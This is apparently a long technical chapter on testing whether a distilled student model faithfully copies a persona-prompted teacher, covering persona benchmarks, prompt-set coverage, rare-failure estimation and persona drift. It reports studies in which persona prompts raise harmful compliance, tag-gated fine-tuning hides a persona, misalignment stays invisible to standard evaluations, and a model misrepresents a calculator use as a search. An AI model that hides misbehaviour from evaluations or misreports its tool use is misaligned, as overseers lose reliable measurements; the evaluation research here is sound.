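In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released *Personascope*, which tests how deeply a model adopts a persona and scores identity separately from conduct. It has 30 items, each with a prompt and a rubric, and GPT-4.1 judges the replies. An item's score is the share of repeated runs in which the reply falls into the target category. Some items contribute to two overall scores that range from 0 to 1.

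Persona-Adoption Depth combines five measures of identity:

- how often the model introduces itself as the character
- how rarely it says that it is an AI
- how rarely it admits to playing a role
- whether it keeps the identity when told to step out of character
- whether the character takes precedence over the default assistant

Value Drift combines six measures of conduct. Two come from harmful requests, and record how much less often the model refuses and how often it engages in character. A third uses a nine-turn conversation to see whether refusals wear down. Two more come from existing tests of values, and the last checks whether the character claims knowledge it couldn't have. (*Personascope* also records answers to a Big Five inventory but leaves them out of both scores.)

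Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways: 32 biographical examples in the context, ordinary fine-tuning, "gated" fine-tuning that produces the persona only when a tag appears in the prompt, and a two-sentence system prompt. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort in nearly the same terms. The table gives their scores and how each type of model answered when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists.

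| Method | Reply about journalists | Persona-Adoption Depth | Value Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in context | Refused | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, with the tag | Suggested restrictive laws and criminal charges | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Suggested finding compromising secrets | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | Suggested, in Voldemort's voice, turning the public against them | 0.99 | 0.64 |

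The experiment by Berczi and colleagues shows that an introduction can't distinguish models whose behavior differs this much. Even the identity scores differ only because *Personascope* challenges the persona after the introduction. The researchers did not distill the fine-tuned models from the prompted one, so the gap between them doesn't measure how well distillation works.

The samples were fairly small, with 32 runs per item for these four versions and eight for most others. The confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. Using a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the four identity scores by at most 0.01 and lowered the prompted model's Value Drift from 0.64 to 0.58.

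Juno's developer would need to replace the Value Drift items. Five of the six measures concern safety refusals and alignment, so a Marie Curie persona scored near zero even when the model adopted it fully. None of the listed items tests whether a model jokes with distressed users, so all four of Juno's students would probably score near zero too.

### Leading questions

Several early *Personascope* results weakened or disappeared when Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones. One question told the gated model to step out of character and describe its situation, and the judge looked for a "subordinate aide" answer. The leading version produced that answer at a rate of 0.80 and the open version at 0.00. The rate at which gated models acknowledged playing a role fell from 0.95 to 0.45, and the rate at which Voldemort justified implausible claims in character fell from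 0.94 to 0.55. The published scores use the open versions.

A leading question can supply information that the student lacks, so asking both models the same one doesn't make the comparison fair. When a user asks "What's your name?", Student B says it is an AI assistant, but if the user asks "You're Juno, aren't you?", it may well agree, as the teacher does.

Scores also depend on how the persona prompt is worded. Four versions that told GPT-4.1 to play Voldemort or stay in character gave Value Drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." alone gave only 0.18, although Persona-Adoption Depth was still 0.85. Shortening a persona prompt before distillation could therefore weaken the persona's effect on the teacher's behavior without much change in the teacher's answers about identity.

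### What a questionnaire is good for

Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat. Contreras collected about 258,000 answers, and software could read 99.96% of them without a judge. A developer can give the same items to every checkpoint during training and investigate any sudden change in the answers. Such a change shows that something in the model has changed, even if the answers don't predict behavior.

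Persona questionnaires are also a direct test when the behavior that matters is self-description. Juno's prompt requires it to give its name, so the operator can test this by asking for the name. Student B fails on the first question. If Student A answers correctly in each of 60 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that it gives its name at least 95% of the time.

For other behavior, a questionnaire can rank the students in the wrong order. Suppose the developer asks each model its name and has it rate two statements from 1 to 5. The answers below are invented.

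| Model | "I often use dry humor" | "What's your name?" | "I stop joking when a user is upset" | Answers matching the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | Juno | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Student A | 3 | Juno | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Student B | 5 | AI assistant | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Student C | 5 | Juno | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Student D | 5 | Juno | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Unprompted base | 2 | AI assistant | 5 | 1 of 3 |

Student A jokes exactly as often as the teacher but loses a point because it never learned to describe its own humor. Student D passes even though it jokes more than the teacher, because the teacher's rating is already at the top of the scale and Student D cannot rate itself any higher.

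Student C gets a perfect score but jokes with 60% of distressed users. Almost any assistant, including the unprompted base, would give the same answer to the last question, so the question can't detect the fault. More questions about compassion would probably produce more perfect answers. To find the fault, the developer has to send C a message from someone in distress and read the reply.

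## How the choice of evaluation prompts hides failures

No metric can detect a fault that the test prompts never trigger. If no test prompt shows a user in distress, Student C passes whether the evaluator measures KL divergence, counts jokes or asks an LLM judge. So the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of metric.

### What an average constrains

Most of the scores that evaluators report are averages over a set of prompts. Grouping the prompts by kind gives

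$$M = \sum_g w_g\, m_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of test prompts of kind $g$, and $m_g$ is the average score on that kind. If the score is a failure rate or a divergence, it can't be negative, so $m_g$ can't exceed $M/w_g$.

A student that fails on 0.5% of a random sample of Juno's traffic can fail on at most 0.53% of ordinary requests, which make up 95% of the traffic. But it could fail on up to 12.5% of identity questions (4% of traffic) or up to 50% of messages from distressed users (1%). If a kind of message is missing from the test set, failures on it don't affect the average.

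The student can appear to match the teacher better than it does if the test prompts are too similar to the training prompts, if the persona makes no difference on most of them, or if they omit the rare cases covered by a rule in the persona prompt.

### Prompts from the same source as the training data

Held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts share any gaps in that source. Suppose a developer has a language model write 10,000 user messages, trains on 9,500 and tests on the other 500. If the model never wrote a message from someone in distress, neither set contains one. The same applies to messages from a trained generator like Choi and colleagues'. More data from the same source won't necessarily help, since Stanton and colleagues' classifiers failed to match their teacher even with extra training images.

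Ye and colleagues tested their medical student models on questions from the same dataset as the training questions. This test can't show whether the effect of the medical prompt extends to other kinds of input, such as a worried parent's question in a long chat.

How much a test on familiar prompts reveals about unfamiliar ones depends on the trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on replies that showed one of two personas. One persona gave unsafe advice and the other was sycophantic. Each training set covered a single subject, such as medicine, and an LLM judge then measured how often the persona appeared in that subject and in others. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed approximately a straight line after a probit transformation:

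$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. Sycophancy was about as frequent in other subjects as in the training subject. Unsafe advice carried over less completely, and the amount depended on which layers were trained. The slope $\beta$ from medicine to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were.

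Suppose two students each show a trait in 98% of replies in the training subject, up from 50% earlier in training. At that earlier point, both showed it in 20% of replies in another subject. The rate in the other subject would rise to 67% with a slope of 0.63, but only to 47% with a slope of 0.37. A test set of held-out prompts from the training subject would still give both students the same score.

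Mukherjee and colleagues want to limit this kind of transfer because their personas are harmful. In a distilled persona, limited transfer is a failure, because the teacher has its prompt in every conversation, whatever the subject. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test humor, so Juno's developer can't assume that it spreads as readily as sycophancy. Testing humor on a few subjects missing from the training prompts would show whether it does.

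### Prompts on which the persona changes nothing

Suppose that the teacher and the unprompted base give the same answer to 80% of the test prompts. A student that has learned nothing still agrees with the teacher on 80%. If $r$ is the share of the remaining prompts on which the student matches the teacher, and it hasn't changed its answers elsewhere, total agreement is

$$A = 0.80 + 0.20\,r$$

An agreement of 90% therefore means that the student has learned the right behavior on only half of the prompts where there was something to learn. A five-point margin is also much looser than it looks, because a student with 95% agreement can be wrong on a quarter of those prompts.

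A persona's effect depends strongly on the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 persona prompts, including a mathematician, a writer and a safety monitor. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. But the safety monitor raised the share of attacks refused on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, personas helped in five categories and hurt in three.

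PRISM is a method that distills a persona only where it helps. The base model writes questions suited to each persona, answers them with and without the persona prompt, and compares the two answers in both orders. PRISM trains a small set of added weights on the questions where the persona's answer wins both times. It also trains a gate that switches those weights on or off for each new message. In one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gate switched them on for about 6% of MMLU questions, 73% to 78% of safety prompts, and 10% to 100% of MT-Bench prompts, depending on the category.

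These percentages measure where a persona improves the answer, so they miss other changes. The lower MMLU scores show that personas also made some answers there worse, and a faithful student would have to lose the same points. The Qwen results also show how easily a badly chosen test set can make a student appear to match its teacher.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench, average | MMLU | Harmful requests refused |
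|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 7.56 | 71.7% | 60.3% |
| Persona prompt matched to the task | 7.53 | 69.0% | 67.3% |
| Distilled, no gate | 7.53 | 67.4% | 59.6% |
| PRISM | 7.76 | 71.7% | 63.7% |

On MT-Bench, the ungated student has exactly the prompted model's average, but so, nearly, does the model with no persona. The average hides what the prompts did, which was to lower the coding score from 7.40 to 6.75 and raise the science and engineering score from 7.95 to 8.55. On harmful requests, where the prompt had a clear effect, the ungated student recovered none of it. (The comparison isn't a strict test of copying, because Hu and colleagues trained one student on all 12 personas, while the prompted model received whichever persona suited the task.)

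### Rare cases and what a clean sample proves

Distressed users send 1% of Juno's messages. In a random sample of 300 messages, the expected number from distressed users is three, and the chance of getting none at all is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. Even when the sample does include some, Student C jokes with only 60% of these users. The chance that a random message exposes the fault is therefore 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, and the chance that 300 messages all fail to expose it is 0.994 to the power of 300, or 16%. About one developer in six would see a perfect result.

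A perfect result still has some value, because it limits how high the failure rate can be. If the student fails on a share $p$ of messages, the chance of no failures in 300 independent draws is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is at least 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a sample of $n$ prompts, the limit is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

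But 1% is also the share of messages that come from distressed users. A student that joked with every one of them would fail on only 1% of messages, so 300 clean replies can't rule out a student that jokes with nearly all of them. The separate test for distressed users described earlier needs about 300 clean replies to those users, and a random sample would need about 30,000 messages to include that many from them.

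The limit also applies only to the distribution that the developer sampled, because $p$ is a weighted average over kinds of message. Student C fails on 0.6% of Juno's current traffic. If the operator puts Juno on a counseling website where 20% of users are in distress, the same student fails on 12%. If the test messages come from a generator that produces no messages about distress, C's failure rate on them is zero. A million clean replies would then correctly show a failure rate below three in a million, but only for that generator's messages.

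In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used several artificial distributions of prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, and found that the estimates varied substantially between distributions. They describe these estimates as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

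A general test can miss failures that occur mostly on inputs it leaves out. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four small models on examples of good behavior on one topic, such as privacy. Bad behavior increased mainly on that topic, so a general alignment test could easily miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4.1 model that kept some misaligned behavior after further training on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples. The model gave no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation but many when the evaluation included a system prompt about coding.

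### Prompts for each clause and its exceptions

The most direct remedy is to write test prompts for every rule in the persona prompt. For Juno, the developer could proceed as follows.

1. Split the prompt into clauses, and note the condition under which each one applies.
2. For each clause, write messages where the condition clearly holds, messages where it clearly doesn't, and borderline ones.
3. Collect several replies to each message from the teacher. These replies are the reference, even where the teacher breaks its own rule.
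4. Collect replies from the student and the unprompted base, and report the results for each clause separately.

OpenAI has done something similar with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 test conversations covering 225 clauses. In one, the developer instructs the bot to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Each conversation has a short rubric defining compliance, which GPT-5 Thinking uses to grade the reply.

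Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The gap was 17 points overall and almost 30 in the section about doing the best work. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they don't reflect how important each clause is or how often it matters in use. The set also has fewer than three conversations per clause. Even a model that passes three tests of a clause could, at the 95% confidence level, still violate it as much as 63% of the time.

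*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 20 prompts for each statement in the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which lowers that limit to 14%. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's guidelines 79% of the time on average but did worse on some important statements, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice. The study also shows that grading against the wording of a rule can penalize helpful replies. OpenAI's guideline on imminent harm called for generic safety advice and a disclaimer, so the judges failed replies that explained how to perform CPR. Grading a student against the teacher's replies avoids this problem, because the teacher's reading of the rule becomes the standard.

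*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the rules from a prompt and generate tests for each one. It also inverts each rule and generates tests from the inverted version. For example, the rule "return only the part-of-speech tag" becomes a rule to return the tag along with its full name. Across 22 prompts, tests from inverted rules led to more violations than tests from the original rules in all four models, with the largest increase in the most capable model.

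Inversion works well for Juno's rule about distress. The inverted rule is to joke when a user is upset, which might lead the tool to write "My dad died last week and I could really use a laugh." This is a good test message because the right answer isn't obvious and can be determined only from the teacher's replies. But the grader in Sharma and colleagues' tool receives only the prompt and the reply. Juno's developer would have to add the user's message to the input so the grader could judge whether a joke was out of place.

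Exceptions deserve extra tests because models often handle them badly. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), 11 models had to find and apply the relevant rules among 200, and they scored lowest on rules with exceptions, at 34.6%. In *SafePyramid* (2026), where models judged conversations against a written safety policy, exceptions caused most models' errors at the middle level of difficulty. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), by contrast, models more often failed to apply a valid exception (3.5% of the relevant replies) than applied one wrongly (1.3%).

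A student of Juno can make either mistake. Student C never applies the exception for distress. Another student might apply it whenever a message contains a sad word, and turn solemn when a user asks for a synonym for "grief" to finish a crossword. That student would get a perfect score on a test with only distressed users.

### Worst groups and other weights

After scoring each clause, the evaluator has to decide how to combine the scores. The table below shows each of Juno's students' distance from the teacher in percentage points, where lower is better. The distance is the gap in joke rates for ordinary requests and distressed users, and the gap in how often the model gives its name when asked about its identity.

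| Student | Mean, weighted by traffic | Mean, three clauses counted equally | Worst clause | Mean, weighted by traffic and the prompt's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 7.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 20.0 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 28.5 | 10.0 | 30 | 27.9 |

Under traffic weighting, Student C looks almost perfect and Student D looks terrible. The worst-clause score puts D ahead of B and C, but it still ranks B below C because it counts a missing name and a joke about someone's grief as equally serious. Separate margins for each clause would correct this.

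A worst-group score is reliable only if every group has enough prompts, because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance. Ahmed and colleagues used 20 prompts for each of 46 statements from OpenAI's guidelines. If a model followed every statement 79% of the time, its lowest measured score would still be around 60%. An evaluator should retest the apparent worst group on new prompts before drawing conclusions.

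The last column shows what happens when the evaluator also weights each kind of message by how much the persona prompt changed the base model's behavior. Let $d(B,T)$ be the distance from the base to the teacher on a message, and $d(S,T)$ the distance from the student to the teacher. The weighted score is

$$M_{\text{effect}} = \frac{\sum_x d(B,T)_x\; d(S,T)_x}{\sum_x d(B,T)_x}$$

where $x$ runs over the test messages. This removes the prompts on which there was nothing to learn, so a student that learned nothing can no longer get a good score from them. In Juno's case, it raises the weight of identity questions from 4% to 7%, because the prompt changes the name completely but changes the joke rate by 56 points. PRISM's gate makes a similar selection, although it keeps the prompts that the persona improves instead of weighting all of them by the size of the change.

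However, Student C gets a perfect score of zero. Messages from distressed users get no weight, as with the evidence ratio for tokens, because the persona prompt didn't change how often the base model jokes with those users.

A developer can also measure how much a clause matters by removing it from the persona prompt and checking how much the prompted model's behavior changes. Without its third instruction, Juno's teacher would presumably joke with distressed users about as often as with everyone else. The teacher's results with and without the clause would then differ by about 60 points on those messages, which would show that the clause matters there and that C behaves as if the clause didn't exist. This method needs one extra run of the teacher for each clause, which is practical for a prompt with three instructions but less so for one with 200.

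### Searching for prompts on which the models disagree

Clause-by-clause tests depend on someone reading the persona prompt and imagining what could go wrong. An automated search can find failures nobody thought of.

The simplest approach is to give both models a varied set of prompts and look for patterns in the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) did this to compare two fine-tuned models with their originals, using 1,000 real user messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, and software grouped similar descriptions. A second method had a model read the replies and looked for differences in that model's internal features.

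One of the fine-tuned models had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods detected that its advice was harmful, although this difference appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons. The other had learned to assume that the user was female, and neither method detected this. Few of the WildChat messages could have prompted the model to reveal the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. Kempf and colleagues also searched for the tokens with the highest KL divergence, but mostly found formatting differences.

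*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for narrower kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. It found differences in contexts as specific as the word "were" in "if you were", which an average over the whole text would hide. Such a method might find that a student is worse than its teacher at predicting the start of a joke. Like the WildChat comparison, though, it can only find differences in the texts it is run on.

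An active search generates new prompts and uses the results to guide later ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one, SURF, to find normal behavior in the wrong context. SURF starts from a written description of a failure and a large list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is about cars".

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes.
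2. The model under test replies, and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and makes their attributes more likely in the next round.
4. The process repeats for up to 20 rounds, usually in about 15 parallel runs.

Murray and colleagues report a failure very close to Student C's. A user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and his friend was crying, and the model answered as if this were an amusing riddle. In a search for replies that stick to the task and ignore distress or other needs, 91% of the final prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a failure, compared with 39% for Opus 4.5. These are success rates for the search, so they don't show how often users encounter the problem.

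To compare a teacher and a student, the developer could replace the judge's score with the difference between the two models' behavior. Each prompt needs several replies from each model, and even ten may be too few. With ten replies each, if the student and teacher both joke in 60% of replies, a few of the 360 prompts in each round will still show a gap of 60 points or more by chance, and the search will favor those prompts' attributes. The developer could sample new replies to the winning prompts to see which gaps are real.

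Prompts on which models disagree are good places to look for failures. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They scored how strongly each of 12 models favored either value and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. All five OpenAI models they checked broke OpenAI's guidelines on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where those five disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these cases to contradictions or ambiguities in the guidelines.

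Something similar may happen with Juno. If the search finds that teacher and student handle jokes differently for users who are grieving but cheerful, the reason may be that the persona prompt doesn't cover that case. The student has still failed to copy the teacher, but rewriting the prompt and distilling again might be the better fix.

### Estimating behavior too rare to sample

A student with millions of users will receive messages that no test set contains. If each message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an appalling reply, a million messages will produce about ten such replies, while a test on 1,000 random messages will almost certainly produce none.

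Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from a small test by measuring the probability of a bad reply to each prompt, even if no bad reply occurs. They convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

Here $1/n$ is the share of prompts that score at least $\psi$. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

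For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a bad reply and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about 0.41. At that rate, the worst prompt in 100,000 would score −0.71, which corresponds to a 13% chance of a bad reply.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that the prompts in the small test and the large deployment come from the same distribution. It would probably fail on Student C if the small test contained only ordinary requests, because the ten highest scores would give no information about a separate group of messages on which C jokes 60% of the time. The method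 would be more useful within a set of messages from distressed users, where it could estimate how badly a seemingly careful student might respond to the worst of 100,000 such messages.

Eshra and colleagues approach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Their method, RARETRAP, starts with random prompts, keeps the share $p_0$ with the most extreme replies, and generates variations that are at least as extreme. It repeats this until some replies cross the chosen threshold. The estimated probability is

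$$\hat p = p_0^{\,k}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

where $k$ is the number of rounds of selection and $n_F$ of the last $N$ prompts cross the threshold. If each round keeps the top 10%, and after three rounds 40 of 100 prompts cross it, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.0004. Ordinary sampling would need thousands of prompts to see even one or two such events, while RARETRAP can work with as few as 200 in total.

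The method needs a score that rises gradually toward the failure, so it works better for reply length than for jokes. The student's probability of starting a joke might serve as that score, if the developer can measure it. The method also uses a mathematical rule to pick sequences of tokens as prompts, rather than using messages from users. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and reports that one existing method tends to overestimate these probabilities.

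### Whether targeted prompts exaggerate the problem

A developer might object that anyone who searches hard enough can make a model fail, and that a student shouldn't be rejected over messages its users will never send. Good evidence supports part of this objection. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared two ways of predicting how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. One replayed a random sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. The other used difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave.

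They looked at behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. For kinds of forbidden content, where both methods applied, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts managed 54%, little better than a coin toss. A developer who wants to know whether users will see more or fewer failures should therefore use real traffic. (Replaying traffic can go wrong too. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system.)

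But a random sample can't replace targeted tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so adversarial tests are still needed for rare and severe failures. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations, far more than most persona developers have.

Some targeted prompts are natural. When Murray and colleagues reworded each prompt that SURF had found in 20 different ways, failure rates fell only slightly and generally stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. A message from a distressed user is also an ordinary message rather than an attack, and Juno's author wrote a rule about such messages because people send them.

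The exaggeration comes mostly from reading a targeted failure rate as an overall one, and the weighted sum at the start corrects this. Suppose the developer tests Student C on 300 messages from distressed users and finds jokes in 60% of the replies. Such messages make up 1% of traffic, so the estimated overall failure rate is 0.6%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. A random sample of 300 messages would estimate the same rate with a standard error of 0.45 points, about 16 times as large. The targeted test is therefore better even for estimating the overall rate, provided that the developer knows the 1% share and the test messages resemble real ones. Messages written to be as provocative as possible would still give too high a figure. If the operator's privacy rules allow it, the developer should use a classifier to find messages from distressed users in past traffic and test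 the student on those.

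## Where a prompt and trained weights behave differently

A student can match its teacher on every kind of message at the start of a conversation and still differ from it later, or when the instructions change. The teacher always has the persona prompt in its context, where the teacher can quote it and other text can contradict it. The student has only its changed weights, so the two may respond differently to a long conversation, a reintroduced persona prompt, a second system prompt, or a request to recite instructions or drop the role.

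### One change to the weights for every input

*Context* can act like a change of weights, but a different change for every token. *Learning without training* (2025) proves this for a single transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models. In each block, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to a layer with weights $W$. Let $a_x$ be the attention output at token $x$ without the persona prompt, and $\delta_x$ the amount by which the prompt changes it. The following change to $W$ has the same effect as the prompt on that layer's input:

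$$\Delta_x = \frac{W\delta_x a_x^{T}}{\|a_x\|^2}, \qquad\text{since}\qquad (W+\Delta_x)\,a_x = W(a_x+\delta_x)$$

Both $a_x$ and $\delta_x$ depend on the token and the text before it, but a student has to use the same weights for every token and context. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) computed the single weight change that best fitted a set of examples, using a small Gemma model. The change worked perfectly for instructions to add or multiply numbers. For naming a country's capital, it reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 79.0% when the instruction was in the prompt. It also stored an invented dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but accuracy fell significantly when the test questions had a different format from the examples.

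A distilled student may still match its teacher, because distillation can adjust many layers together and the resulting network can respond differently to different inputs. But training fits the weights to particular examples, and a training set of single questions contains no 60-turn conversations or orders to ignore the persona.

### Long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned character during a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*.

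1. Two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds.
2. For each round, the evaluator replaces the other speaker's message with a fixed probe question and has the tested copy answer it. The answer doesn't become part of the conversation.
3. A short program scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the system prompt is "Always reply in French", for example, the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French.

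One experiment used 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations. As the conversations went on, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less, and gradually began to follow the other speaker's.

Li and colleagues suspected that drift results from attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the prompt as the conversation grows. In one part of a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped sharply between turns. They acknowledge that this shows only that drift and attention decay occur together. If attention decay is the main cause, a student should drift less than its teacher because it doesn't rely on a prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may also contribute to drift. Sycophancy could affect a student as much as its teacher.

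*Persistent Personas?* tested seven newer models over more than 100 rounds. It generated long dialogues in advance, cut them off at ten points, and placed each portion before the same test questions. Personas faded faster when users asked for help with tasks, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. The models' responses also became more like the ones they gave without a persona. By the last round, software that searched for wording typical of either the persona or the no-persona version found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns. Larger models drifted less, but still drifted. Juno's teacher mostly handles ordinary requests, so its joke rate would probably fall from 60% toward the base model's 4%.

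Trained personas can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three open models that separates their default assistant character from hundreds of others. They then tracked the models' position along this direction during conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Juno's developer should therefore test what happens when a user reveals distress at turn 40, as well as in the first message.

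Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift in the trained assistant character during real coding sessions. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy. They also asked the same question after equally long meaningless filler, to separate the effects of content and length. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session. The drift was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily. A short scripted reminder restored the usual behavior in nearly all the models tested with it.

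Direct comparisons suggest that training often makes a persona more stable than prompting does. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public deliberations and measured how accurately a classifier could identify the speaker of each turn. In one set of simulations, accuracy for GPT models with only prompts fell by 38 to 45 percentage points between early and late turns. For fine-tuned models, the change ranged from a 3-point drop to a 13-point gain. Some fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognize as the conversation went on, possibly because the conversation came to resemble their training data. A student's persona might therefore become stronger over the same number of turns in which its teacher's weakens.

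However, the training method affects how consistent a persona stays over a long conversation. Xu and colleagues measured consistency with a character profile at 10 and 60 turns. The score of their on-policy student, which was trained on its own conversations of up to 40 turns, fell from 88.2 to 83.0, while that of a model fine-tuned on ready-made dialogues fell from 82.0 to 60.0. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that models trained by imitation tend to drift, and that reinforcement learning kept them more consistent. Juno's students were trained by imitation, so the developer can't assume they are stable.

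To compare the models over a long conversation, the developer can copy conversations at turns 1, 10, 30 and 60 and ask both models the same questions. In one version of the test, each model should continue its own conversation, as it would with users. In another, both should continue the same conversation, which shows whether they differ even with identical history. It matters which model wrote the shared history, because the teacher's earlier jokes give the student examples to follow. A few measurement points may be enough, since *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked KL divergence from a reference model over about ten turns and found that it leveled off instead of growing without limit.

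### Prompt Baking

Bhargava and colleagues designed *Prompt Baking* (2024) to make prompted behavior last. They minimized the same forward KL divergence as Askell and colleagues, but used replies written by the prompted model and trained only a small set of added weights. Partly trained ("half-baked") versions of their "always sad" student consistently wrote moderately sad text instead of alternating between neutral and very sad replies.

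They also checked how closely the two models' log-likelihoods for replies to new questions agreed. The paper's text says $r^2$ rose from −16.24 to 0.96, while a figure caption says it rose from 0.69 to 0.98. These are probably different statistics, since a squared correlation can't be negative, but a measure of how well one model's values directly predict the other's can be. If 0.69 is the initial squared correlation, much of the final agreement existed before training, because some replies are more predictable than others.

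On each of six benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science and common sense, the students came within 1.4 percentage points of the prompted model, whose prompt consisted of worked examples. With prompts that gave instructions, they came within 8%. On Li and colleagues' drift test, the students' scores stayed almost constant while the prompted model's declined. Bhargava and colleagues count reduced drift among the "desirable divergences" from the prompted model.

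Adding the prompt back often improved the student further. With its worked examples restored, the student scored 1.4 points higher on GSM8K than the 79.6% Meta published for the prompted model. Repeatedly training the student to match its own prompted behavior raised its accuracy on instruction-following tasks 15% to 40% above that of the original prompted model.

These gains suggest that a prompt and trained weights can reinforce each other. This helps with arithmetic but can exaggerate a persona. If Student A jokes in 60% of ordinary replies without the prompt and 75% with it, restoring the prompt has made it a worse copy. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) saw a similar increase with historical characters such as Darwin in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* A judge rated how well Llama 3.3 70B expressed a character's worldview from 0 to 100, and the average was 59.0 with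 a prompt alone and 86.8 with both fine-tuning and the prompt. However, Claude wrote the training examples, so some of the increase may come from Llama learning a stronger performance than its own.

### When Context Returns

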